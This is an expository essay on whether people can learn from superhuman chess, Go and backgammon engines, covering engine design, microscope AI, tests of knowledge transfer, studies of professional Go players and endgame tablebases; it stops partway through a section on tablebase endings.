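# Learning from superhuman game engines: a test of whether interpretability can pass knowledge to people

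## Why strong game engines are a test for interpretability

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess, Go or backgammon. The best engines have long been stronger than the best people. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to its developers, the free chess engine Stockfish is now stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

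An engine that outplays everyone may contain knowledge about the game that nobody has worked out, which people could perhaps learn. Players have tried to learn from engines by copying their moves, reducing their play to rules and having their moves explained. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, adds another method, which is to extract the knowledge from the engine itself. Whether any of these methods works also matters outside games, because some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe assume that people can acquire a stronger system's knowledge.

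### From position to move

Most engines have two parts. A search looks ahead through possible sequences of moves from the current position, and an evaluation scores the positions the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue also used it.

Stockfish still works this way. The Stockfish FAQ explains its search through the simplest version, minimax. White picks the move that leaves the highest score after Black's best reply, Black picks the move that leaves the lowest, and the program repeats this one half-move deeper each time. Chess offers 20 moves in the starting position and usually more later on, so even at millions of positions per second, a full minimax search would reach a depth of only eight or perhaps ten half-moves. Stockfish therefore drops most branches early, searches doubtful ones less deeply and follows important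 ones, such as checks, further. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move. Because it searches so selectively, Stockfish occasionally misses short checkmates that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

People could once read Stockfish's evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version as a weighted sum of handwritten features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. A neural network has since replaced that sum, so whatever Stockfish now computes about king safety is no longer in a labelled line of code. The Stockfish team says it trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, with scores from a network of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

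Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of 100 centipawns once meant an advantage worth roughly one pawn. Because Stockfish's neural evaluation depends much less on counting pieces, its developers rescaled the unit. A score of +1.0 pawn now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances and a nearly certain draw. They calibrated the scale on games Stockfish played against itself, so it is a poor guide to how a club player would do from the same position.

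Player strength is measured in Elo ratings, where only the difference between ratings has meaning. A player rated d points higher is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half. That is about three quarters for a lead of 200. *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) gives 90% for a lead of 400 and 99.7% for 1,000, and puts modern Stockfish near 3700 and Kasparov just under 2800. The comparison is rough because ratings from separate pools of opponents are not directly comparable, and the Stockfish developers consider a rating on the human scale almost impossible to establish. To establish one, a human would have to keep playing Stockfish until they had a handful of draws and wins.

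AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, keeps the division into search and evaluation but changes both. Its neural network takes in a position s and returns a policy p and a value v, written (p, v) = f(s). The policy gives a probability for each move. The value estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step, a simulation favours moves that have few visits so far, a high policy probability, and a high average value across the positions they have led to. Promising moves collect more visits, and AlphaZero chooses its move by the visit counts.

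The network starts with random parameters θ and improves through games against itself. After these games the training procedure adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game and π is the distribution of visits that the search arrived at. The squared term punishes a wrong forecast of the result. The term with the logarithm pulls the policy towards the moves that the search ended up preferring, so that the next search begins from a better guess. The last term merely keeps the parameters small. No human game enters at any point.

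Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against the 2016 Stockfish and lost none. It searched 80 thousand positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Since AlphaZero searched nearly 900 times fewer positions per second, more of its strength presumably lies in its network's evaluation of each one. This partly explains why AlphaZero became the favourite engine of people who hope to learn from one.

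### A move and a number

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most chess players would capture a pawn with the rook (Rxh5) and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1. This is the only way for White to keep an advantage, even though it takes pressure off the king, starts a slow plan and gives Black time to respond.

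AlphaZero's output doesn't explain why the retreat works. The 2023 preprint of the same study reproduces part of the search behind the move as a list of further moves: Black's king goes to g7, a white rook goes to e1, the black queen goes to e5, and so on for eight white moves, with White better at the end. A student can check that list and ask the engine how much worse the rook capture scores. But he can't learn from either which feature of the position makes the retreat right, and he would need to know that to find a similar move in a different position.

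The researchers wrote the explanation that accompanies the diagram, which is that White is regrouping the pieces towards the queen's side of the board. They add that such ideas are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and describe them as "roughly" dynamic manoeuvres that span the board. Stockfish doesn't explain its moves either. According to its FAQ, it supplies evaluations and a best move, and the websites that tag moves as blunders or brilliancies add those tags themselves.

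### Microscope AI

The idea that people might find the reasons by looking inside the network has a history in AI safety. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (November 2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarized the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. According to Hubinger, most plans for advanced AI assume that somebody will build agents, systems that act in the world on their own. Olah instead proposed training a model to predict data, using interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and letting people act on those findings. He called this microscope AI. Applied to Google Translate, for example, it would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the model, so they would not need its translations.

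Commenting on Hubinger's post, Olah called the summary pretty accurate and credited the term to Nick Cammarata. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, said the safety benefit comes from a microscope not modeling the downstream consequences of its own outputs.

Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he placed most of his hope in other uses of interpretability. The proposal would require either the whole field of machine learning to change direction or a leading group to be far enough ahead to use the slower method without being overtaken.

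A second doubt applies more directly to games. Olah guessed that networks become easier to read as they approach human ability, because they form cleaner concepts, and that beyond human level the concepts stay clean but become increasingly alien. Asked where a Go engine would fall, he said he was speculating, but that it must have abstractions human players lack, and he hoped people could still understand them with effort. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post in the same comment thread, thought the evidence was weak because it came from image classifiers. He also objected that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network's wiring. Humans have many concepts that other humans find simple but that neuroscientists cannot identify from neurons.

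The microscope proposal depends on getting knowledge out of a network and into a person, and AlphaZero can test that step. Strictly speaking, it is the wrong kind of system for a microscope, because its makers trained it to act.

That step also supports a different hope, which does not require anyone to give up agents. An overseer, meaning a person who must judge the decisions of a more capable system, might do the job better after learning some of what the system knows. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out that an expert who takes advice from a superhuman strategist has to delegate without being able to verify the advice completely. Common ways of explaining AI decisions don't help much here, because they assume a user who understands the problem and can easily judge the right action. Such a user can spot from an explanation that the system was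 relying on something silly. But an expert faced with a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished the commentators, has no right answer to compare it with.

### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues draw human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H is what humans know, including their concepts and the abilities that rest on them, and M is the same for machines. They argue that most interpretability research stays in the overlap, M∩H, because it looks inside networks for things that people can already name. The new knowledge that humanity could learn from a machine lies in M−H, the part of the machine's circle outside the human one.

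The picture is useful, but H is what humanity as a whole knows, which can be much more than any one player knows. A player can improve a great deal by learning from an engine something that other players have known for a century, and that improvement would not be evidence about M−H.

What M−H consists of depends on where superhuman play comes from. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not have. An engine that finds a forced win by examining every defence is using computing power. A person can replay the winning line afterwards, but he learns nothing he can use in another position except to calculate more, and he cannot look at 80 thousand positions per second. A new combination of familiar ideas could teach a player more. Chess players already know about retreating a queen and switching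 play to the other wing, but they could learn when to do so while an attack appears to be under way. There may not yet be words for a wholly new idea. The study sets computing power aside and treats the other two sources as superhuman knowledge, and only those two are candidates for teaching as concepts.

It is hard to say how much of an engine's lead comes from each source. Carlini provides a partial measurement from a project that ran modern Stockfish on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a desktop processor from 1995. He attributes 720 of the 1,335 Elo points gained since then to better programming and the rest to faster hardware. In a 100-game match, the modern engine on the old machine beat Crafty, a competitive 1996 engine running on current hardware, with 78 wins, 17 draws and 5 losses. The 720 points don't all reflect chess knowledge, because much of the better programming consists of better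 ways to decide which branches to skip when calculating. Anything a person could learn is more likely to be in the neural evaluation, but even there the Elo gain doesn't show whether the content is an idea or thousands of small corrections.

### Four yardsticks

People mean very different things when they say that they have learned from an engine. Four tests help to sort the claims.

1. Transfer: the learner does better on new positions, without the engine's help.
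2. Statement: someone can put the lesson into words or rules that a third person could use.
3. Faithfulness: the lesson reflects what the engine actually computes.
4. Error detection: the learner can tell when the engine is wrong.

Testing for transfer, meaning whether people can apply what they learned to new positions, rules out memorization as the reason for their success. A grandmaster who has memorized an engine's first fifteen moves in an opening plays them perfectly but may not know what to play on the sixteenth. Testing for transfer also avoids mistaking a feeling of understanding for actual understanding, which is a problem in research on explanations because it often relies on asking people how well they understood. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) instead measured what people could predict, and concluded that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough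 to teach people an active learning strategy.

Lessons from a machine can also make people play worse. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave people symbolic theories that a machine had learned about simple two-person games. Players did significantly better than those who learned alone when the theories fell within a "cognitive window", a limit on what a person can take in and apply, and significantly worse when the theories fell outside it. A study of engine lessons therefore needs a comparison with unaided practice. Without one, it may credit the lessons with improvement that came from practice and miss any harm they did.

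Putting knowledge into words matters because knowledge that stays in one expert's intuition doesn't reach anyone else. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's discovery can change a human culture only if people can easily recognise it as superior, learn it from others, and pass it on. Words are probably not the only way to pass on knowledge, since a teacher can also use well-chosen examples, but they are the easiest to check.

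Of the standards for judging an explanation, chess players need faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects the model's actual computation, the least. A made-up reason for a queen's retreat is still useful to a grandmaster if it helps him find such moves. An overseer needs the real reason, because he wants to predict what the system will do in cases that are new to both of them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) distinguish explanations that reflect a model's computation from "some alternative rationalisation". They acknowledge that their own method, which predicts human concepts from the network's activations, shows correlation but doesn't establish whether AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

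Error detection is the hardest of the four and the closest to what safety requires. Superhuman engines make mistakes, such as missing short checkmates because Stockfish prunes the lines that lead to them. A student who has only learned to prefer the moves the engine prefers will agree with it even when it is wrong. Training people to agree with an engine could in principle raise their scores on the transfer test while making them worse overseers.

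Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a related three-level scale for machine learning in 1988, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates. A weak learner gets better at prediction as it receives data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the data themselves. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated ultra-strong learning in an experiment thirty years later. Their participants could not work out a relational concept from examples, but applied it correctly once they had the definition that the program had learned.

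By Michie's standard AlphaZero is a weak learner, because it improves with experience but outputs no theory. The interesting attempts to learn from it try to add a separate way to teach people what it has learned. If people play better after studying well-chosen positions, that meets Michie's demand for better human performance, even if nobody has written down a symbolic rule. Michie's standard doesn't test whether the lesson is faithful to the machine's workings, or whether people can catch the machine's errors. A program could qualify as ultra-strong by teaching people a useful rule that has little to do with how it works.

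### Why games

Few subjects suit this test as well as chess. Games end in a win, a loss or a draw, and Elo ratings use the results to measure skill from beginner to world champion. Centuries of theory give a fairly good estimate of H, so researchers can judge whether an idea is new. McGrath and colleagues add that the truth about a position can ultimately be verified, and that chess mixes intuition with move-by-move calculation. AlphaZero has the further advantage that any human concepts inside it cannot have come from human games.

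Complete tables of perfect play exist only for chess positions with a few pieces. For all other positions, the best available standard is a strong engine, so "the right move" often means the move the engine rates highest, and a pupil's progress means agreeing more often with the engine that teaches him. Strategies outside games are even harder to verify. Andrulis and colleagues note that a representative real-world trial of a superhuman strategy is often impossible. If knowledge transfer fails in chess, which has clear scores and expert pupils, there is little reason to expect it to work better in a field that has neither.

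Filan had suggested Go as a test of microscope AI for much the same reasons. In his review, he noted that Go players had had free access to engines stronger than AlphaGo for a couple of years, and that the engines' moves and win estimates had changed how people thought about the game. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside an engine.

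## What players learned by studying engine moves and evaluations

The oldest way to learn from an engine is to compare a player's moves with the engine's, without looking inside it. The player goes through one of his games with the engine running and stops where it would have moved differently. He plays through a few continuations and checks how the engine would answer the alternatives. Then he guesses why its move was better and tries the idea in his next games.

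A chess player has to guess why an engine chose a move, but the engine can help him test the guess. Suppose he thinks it pushes a pawn because the enemy king has few squares to move to. He can put the king where it has more squares, change nothing else, and see whether the engine still pushes the pawn. A few such trials give him some idea of when his explanation holds. Without them, he may learn a rule that is far too broad, or only the right move for a position he will never see again.

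### Three ideas that players took from engines

Neural networks changed expert play in backgammon long before they did in chess or Go. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes the program's effect on opening moves. For decades, most experts who opened with a roll of 4 and 1 used the 1 to put a lone checker on their own five-point, a move called slotting. If the opponent fails to hit that checker, a second one can usually join it on the next turn, and the two then hold one of the most valuable points on the board. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to split the two checkers farthest from home.

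The case against slotting is easy to follow. Fifteen of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the lone checker, which then has to cover 20 points of the board again. A checker split from the back pair loses only two points of progress if it is hit. Experts already knew the risk of slotting but thought the five-point was worth it. TD-Gammon helped them weigh the risk against the benefit. A program can play out both positions thousands of times with random dice and count the results, and splitting came out ahead by a few hundredths of a point per game.

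Tournament backgammon players largely gave up slotting with opening rolls of 4-1 and 5-1. With 2-1, however, slotting is still about as good as splitting, so players who concluded that slotting is a mistake had overgeneralized. They didn't really need a general rule, because the opening roll can't be a double, which leaves only 15 different rolls, and most people can memorize 15 moves.

The best-known chess lesson from AlphaZero is a general plan, which is to advance the rook's pawn (the pawn on the outermost file) towards the opponent's castled king. It is one of the themes that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the women's international master Natasha Regan describe in *Game Changer* (2019), which draws on their study of a large collection of AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero often pushes this pawn to the sixth rank, next to the pawns that shelter the king. There it takes away an escape square,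 so the defender has to watch for checkmate on the back rank for the rest of the game. The pawn can also keep the king shut in once most of the pieces have gone, when a king should be heading for the centre.

Masters had attacked with the rook's pawn for generations, mostly to open the file and give mate quickly. AlphaZero also advanced it in quiet positions, to gain a long-term advantage. This was a new use of a familiar idea, the kind of superhuman knowledge that people have a fair chance of learning.

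Sadler and Regan put the plan into words, but their reasons were their own interpretations of the moves as strong players, and they did not check them against the network's computation. The main games they present are also ones that AlphaZero won. Readers see many pawn advances that worked and few that would have failed, so they learn less about when not to advance the pawn. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, named AlphaZero in 2019 as an influence on his play. This is good evidence that the ideas reached the highest level of chess, though it doesn't measure how much anyone improved.

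The most famous engine move in Go came in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview with David Silver of DeepMind, who was in Seoul for the match. He says players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. The usual objection to pressing from so high is that it gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

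According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the same shoulder hit on the fifth line. It could estimate this because that version had first learned from human games. Its search still favoured the move because the positions that followed looked good. Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge. Players have certainly stopped ruling out a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but they can't learn when to play it from one move in one position.

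Players learned far more from the early 3-3 invasion. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. The opponent can then take the corner by playing underneath that stone, on the 3-3 point. Teachers used to advise against invading early, because it gives the player who claimed the corner a wall of stones facing the centre, which is useful for the rest of the game. A later version of AlphaGo, which beat dozens of top players online around New Year 2017, invaded early anyway. It also left out an exchange on the second line that invaders usually played to finish the sequence. Leaving it out gives up a little territory but keeps weak points in the wall, which makes the wall less valuable.

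Professionals soon adopted the early invasion. They can explain the reason for it in a couple of sentences, they meet the same corner in game after game, and they can check the result with an engine each time. No other engine idea seems to have passed so completely into human knowledge. According to Silver, top players now also study AlphaGo Zero's own corner sequences. He says that in 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games, rediscovered the sequences people play and later dropped some of them for its own.

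### Whether professionals got better

Examples like these cannot show whether players as a group improved, so researchers have used engines to grade very large numbers of human moves. Even a clear improvement could come from memorising the engine's openings, having a practice partner that is always available, or understanding the game better.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo, a free Go engine far stronger than any human, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the win rate after each move with the win rate after KataGo's best move, and adjusted for differences between players so that an influx of stronger professionals would not look like learning. Move quality changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory,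 then rose substantially.

They also measured how novel each game was by finding the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. It should come later as more games are recorded, and for decades it did, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

The researchers estimated how good these first new moves were compared with all other moves. Their coefficients imply the following averages, in points on their quality index, where an ordinary move from before superhuman AI is set at zero.

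| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary moves. They had once been clearly worse than ordinary moves, but after 2016 they were only slightly worse. Each game has only one first new move among the 60 moves that the researchers examined, so these moves account directly for only about 3% of the total improvement. Exploration may also have helped indirectly, because every position after the first new move is new too, but most of the measured gain came in moves that the study classes as ordinary.

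A rise after 2016 leaves open what players were learning from. In an earlier paper, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals in official matches between January 2014 and March 2020. They measured the shortfall of each human move as

Δ = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the human's move)

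where V is the engine's estimate of the player's winning chances. The average move cost 3.49 percentage points but the median move only 1.68, which means that a minority of bad moves did much of the damage.

The researchers divided their data at March 2016, when professionals could first see AlphaGo's moves, and October 2017, when they could first use open-source engines such as Leela Zero. Players could run these engines on any position, see how the engine would continue, and watch the winning chances change as they tried alternatives. The researchers found that players improved after the second date, but that seeing AlphaGo's moves alone may not have helped them meaningfully. They concluded that people learn from an AI's reasoning processes rather than from its mere actions.

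These tools display continuations and scores, which are "reasoning" only in a loose sense. The same kind of output failed to explain AlphaZero's queen retreat. The tools also let players ask about their own games as often as they like, which may matter as much as seeing the search. Players had only 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's games before the new tools arrived, so some of the later improvement could be a delayed effect of studying those games.

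*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Shin's group also looked at Go players who were serving in the Korean army and had no access to the open-source engine. Their play did not improve significantly, while that of their peers with access did. Both groups lived through the same years after AlphaGo, so access to the engine is the most likely cause of the difference. However, soldiers may also have less time for Go and fewer strong opponents.

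The same review summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality was stable until a free engine appeared in 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The early plateau seems more consistent with players working through a limited stock of lessons than with engines steadily deepening their understanding of Go, which might have produced slower, longer gains. However, the last improvements in any skill are usually the hardest, which could also explain the plateau.

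### Memorised openings or new understanding

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorisation explained the improvement. They first removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still showed a similar improvement after 2016, and the first new moves among them still came earlier in the game. They then split the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could not have memorised the best reply to the whole board. Move quality still rose in the blocks from move 21 to move 50. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's best line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

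Together these results rule out the simplest form of memorisation, in which a player reproduces an engine's game from the first move. But Go players also memorise shorter sequences. Four corners that each follow a well-known sequence can produce a board position that has never occurred before, and a player can still play much of it from memory. An opponent's mistake may also be familiar, since anyone with an engine can prepare the punishment in advance. A memorised move can also score well without being KataGo's first choice. The player may have learned it from another engine, or as the second-best option.

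The improvement between moves 21 and 50 is the hardest to explain by memorisation, because by then the corners have begun to affect each other and players must choose among the sequences they know. Choosing well requires some judgement of the whole board, so this improvement counts as transfer, although it was measured with an engine, KataGo, that has at least one serious blind spot. Move records can't show whether the players could state what they had learned.

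Practice is a separate explanation for players' improvement, and the best evidence for it comes from early chess computers. In *Training with AI* (2023), Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied chess computers that went on sale decades before AlphaZero. These machines did not reach all players at the same time, so the researchers could compare players who could train with one against players who could not. Access to a chess computer improved performance by substituting for human training partners where these were scarce. The machines were weaker than the best humans, so the players who improved had not learned superhuman ideas from them.

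Some of the improvement in Go could also have come from more practice. A professional in 2018 could play against an engine at any time, for as long as they liked, and have it point out every mistake. But practice alone doesn't easily explain the new corner sequences. If engines had only provided more practice, players would have become better at the Go they already played, and would have had no reason to start invading at the 3-3 point in the same years.

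Players also began to play more like the engines. *Hybrid social learning* cites research that replayed 300 years of human games through an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero. Over that period, players chose the same moves as the algorithm more and more often, and the rate rose steeply after 2017, when such an algorithm became publicly available. The earlier rise shows that people had been finding some of these moves on their own, while the steep rise fits the hypothesis that they had started copying the algorithm.

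*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites other research that found play converged on fewer patterns after AI. This convergence can occur alongside the increase in novelty. The study of 5.8 million moves measures novelty by how early a game leaves the historical record, while convergence means that players use a smaller range of patterns at any one time. If everyone replaces the old corner sequences with the same few new ones but combines them differently across the board, their games differ more from past games and resemble each other more.

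Players' convergence on the same moves doesn't by itself show whether they understand what they are copying. People can agree because they see that something is right, as mathematicians do about a proof, or because they took it from the same source, as students do with an answer sheet. But when thousands of professionals agree about an opening, they provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separate judgments would, since they may all have learned it from the same engine.

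### Living with unsettled positions

In October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change across whole games of Go in how strongly the different parts of the board depend on each other, which they call strategic tension. A player can deal with each local fight separately when tension is low, but a single move can change the fate of several groups of stones at once when it is high.

They started with KataGo's prediction of which player will end up owning each point. They divided the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones of empty points, added a stone at a random place, and recorded how the predicted ownership of each group and zone changed. After many repetitions, they gave every pair i and j a link of weight

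w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δᵢ·Δⱼ| · √(Eᵢ·Eⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between the two, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, so distant pairs count for less. Δ is the change in predicted ownership, so the link is strong if the two tend to change together, in the same or opposite directions. E adjusts for features such as how close a group is to capture and how large a zone is, and 19 is the width of the board. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these weights. It roughly measures how far a disturbance in one place can spread through the network. Summing the average tension over the first 200 moves gives a total for a set of games.

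This total rose in professional games from 1980 to 2026, and a linear trend explains 64% of the variation (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). The researchers fitted the trend to 12 averages, each of about 150 games from a four-year period (three years for the last). Averaging removes most of the variation between individual games, so the trend is a poor guide to any single game.

The rise also began too early for AlphaGo to have caused all of it. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, accelerated after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first acceleration coincided with early engines that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But professionals could still beat those engines while giving them a large head start, and it isn't obvious why they would have copied a weaker player. Other changes in the same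 years might have had a similar effect, such as the growing strength of Chinese and Korean players, the spread of online play or a different mix of tournaments in the records. A correlation over time cannot separate these from the influence of engines. It would be more informative to compare players with and without engines in the same year, as in the comparison with the Korean soldiers.

The researchers argue that general improvement can't be the reason, because tension falls as skill rises. Beginners' games have even more tension than random play because beginners fight in close contact all over the board. This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares beginners with strong amateurs, all from 2018 and 2019. The differences between those two groups may be quite unlike the differences between professionals of 1990 and professionals of 2020.

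Their most useful evidence on whether professionals copied engines comes from simple habits of play. Compared with human professionals, a mixed collection of tournament engines played farther from the previous move, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Professionals shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures, which is not what we would expect if they had imitated the look of these games. Leela Zero's values, though, were already close to human ones, so there was little about its spacing to imitate. The rise in tension in human games probably did not come from a change in where players put their stones relative to the previous move.

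Cerioli and colleagues take the rise as a sign that players have learned from AI to stop simplifying positions too soon. If they are right, players have learned something that is hard to memorise, because deciding to leave a fight unresolved requires judging the whole board. However, in balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame, while the tournament engines' rates seemed to stay low. The researchers conclude that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than engines do.

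### How far the gains last

These errors occur at a stage of the game that the largest study leaves out. Shin and colleagues stopped at move 60 because earlier research suggested that people learn from AI mainly early in the game. Games in the Korean data average 216 moves, so the study measured improvement in little more than the first quarter of an average game. Choi and colleagues, who analysed about 750,000 moves, also found the largest improvement in the early stages.

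In the Korean data, the gap between humans and the engine is small at first, widens in the early and middle part of the game and narrows towards the end. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that choosing a move gets harder as the board fills up and stones interfere with each other more, then easier as fewer moves remain possible. The opening therefore gives players the most opportunity to reuse what they learned at home. The middlegame demands more calculation, and players can learn little about that from an engine.

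In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo by two to one, a rare test over whole games. He received a two-stone handicap in all three games, which headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leave out. According to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Yonhap news agency, the engine estimated at the start of the second game that he led by 18.5 points and had a 99% chance of winning. He had five hours per game plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds.

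KataGo ran on four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card from 2020. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that it also had to stop computing while Shin Jin-seo was thinking. The second game lasted 290 moves and nearly five hours, so the engine could have used at most about 48 minutes.

He was not the favourite even on these terms. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* rates AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900.

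By the Elo formula, a player 1,285 points behind can expect about one point from 1,600 even games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* states that humans will lose every match. The South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as quoted in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reported that KataGo had also dominated earlier games in which it gave professionals two stones. Many observers thought a single win would be a success for Shin Jin-seo.

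Shin Jin-seo lost the first game. His winning chances began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead. In the second game, he opened with a long, known corner sequence that ran to move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. At move 160 he cut off a group of white stones in the centre, which increased his lead from six points to eight but complicated the position. His winning chances later fell as low as 89%, but he won by 4.5 points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls this the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game. In the third game he avoided large fights and won by 11.5 points.

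If the starting estimate of 18.5 points is right, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. He would probably have lost both without the handicap, although players who are ahead often give up a few points for safety. The series shows that the best human, with much more time, can stay within two stones of a superhuman engine running on modest hardware for a whole game, including the middlegame, where memorised sequences are of little use.

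It is harder to say how much of this he owes to engines. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* describes him as studying extensively with AI, and his accuracy has earned him the nickname "Shintelligence". But he might have been the strongest player of his generation without engines, and no player from before 2016 faced KataGo on the same terms for comparison. His winning games partly support each explanation. They show a prepared opening sequence, accurate calculation under pressure in the centre, and sound judgement of which positions to avoid. The last may be the most instructive. He kept his lead by avoiding positions in which he expected KataGo to be stronger, rather than trying to outplay it in a complicated fight.

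## Turning perfect endgame tables into rules people can use

A Go player who studies with KataGo is learning from a very strong engine that sometimes makes mistakes. Chess tablebases, which are complete tables for endings with few pieces, give the right result for every position but no reasons. Anyone who proposes a rule for such an ending can check it against every position, so if people can turn a machine's knowledge into rules anywhere, they should be able to do it for these endings.

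### Working backward from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase by working backward from checkmate. It lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks every position in which White can move to one of these as a win in one. Next it finds the positions in which every legal Black move leads to a marked White win, then the positions from which White can reach those, and it repeats these two steps. When a pass over the list marks nothing new, White can't force a win from any of the remaining positions. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

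If d(p) is the number of moves White needs to give mate from position p, and q stands for the positions one legal move away, then

White to move: d(p) = 1 + the smallest d(q)

Black to move: d(p) = the largest d(q)

Checkmate counts as 0, and a position that White can't win counts as infinity. White tries to reach checkmate as quickly as possible, while Black tries to delay it. Neither formula includes plans, threats or weak squares.

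Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, calculated the size of a table for queen against two bishops. The two kings can be placed in 462 ways, counting mirrored and rotated boards as the same. Each bishop can stand on 32 squares and the queen on 64, which gives 462 × 32 × 32 × 64 = 30,277,632 positions. At two bytes each, they fill about 58 megabytes, which was a lot for a computer in 1988. Complete tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

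The method guarantees correct answers only if the program has no bugs. The only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to validate a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two.

### Roycroft and the two bishops

In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs completed a table for king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess players had assumed this ending was generally a draw, because the defender could use a fortress that Kling and Horwitz had published in 1851, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it. Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from nearly every position. But the longest wins take more than 50 moves, and a player can normally claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

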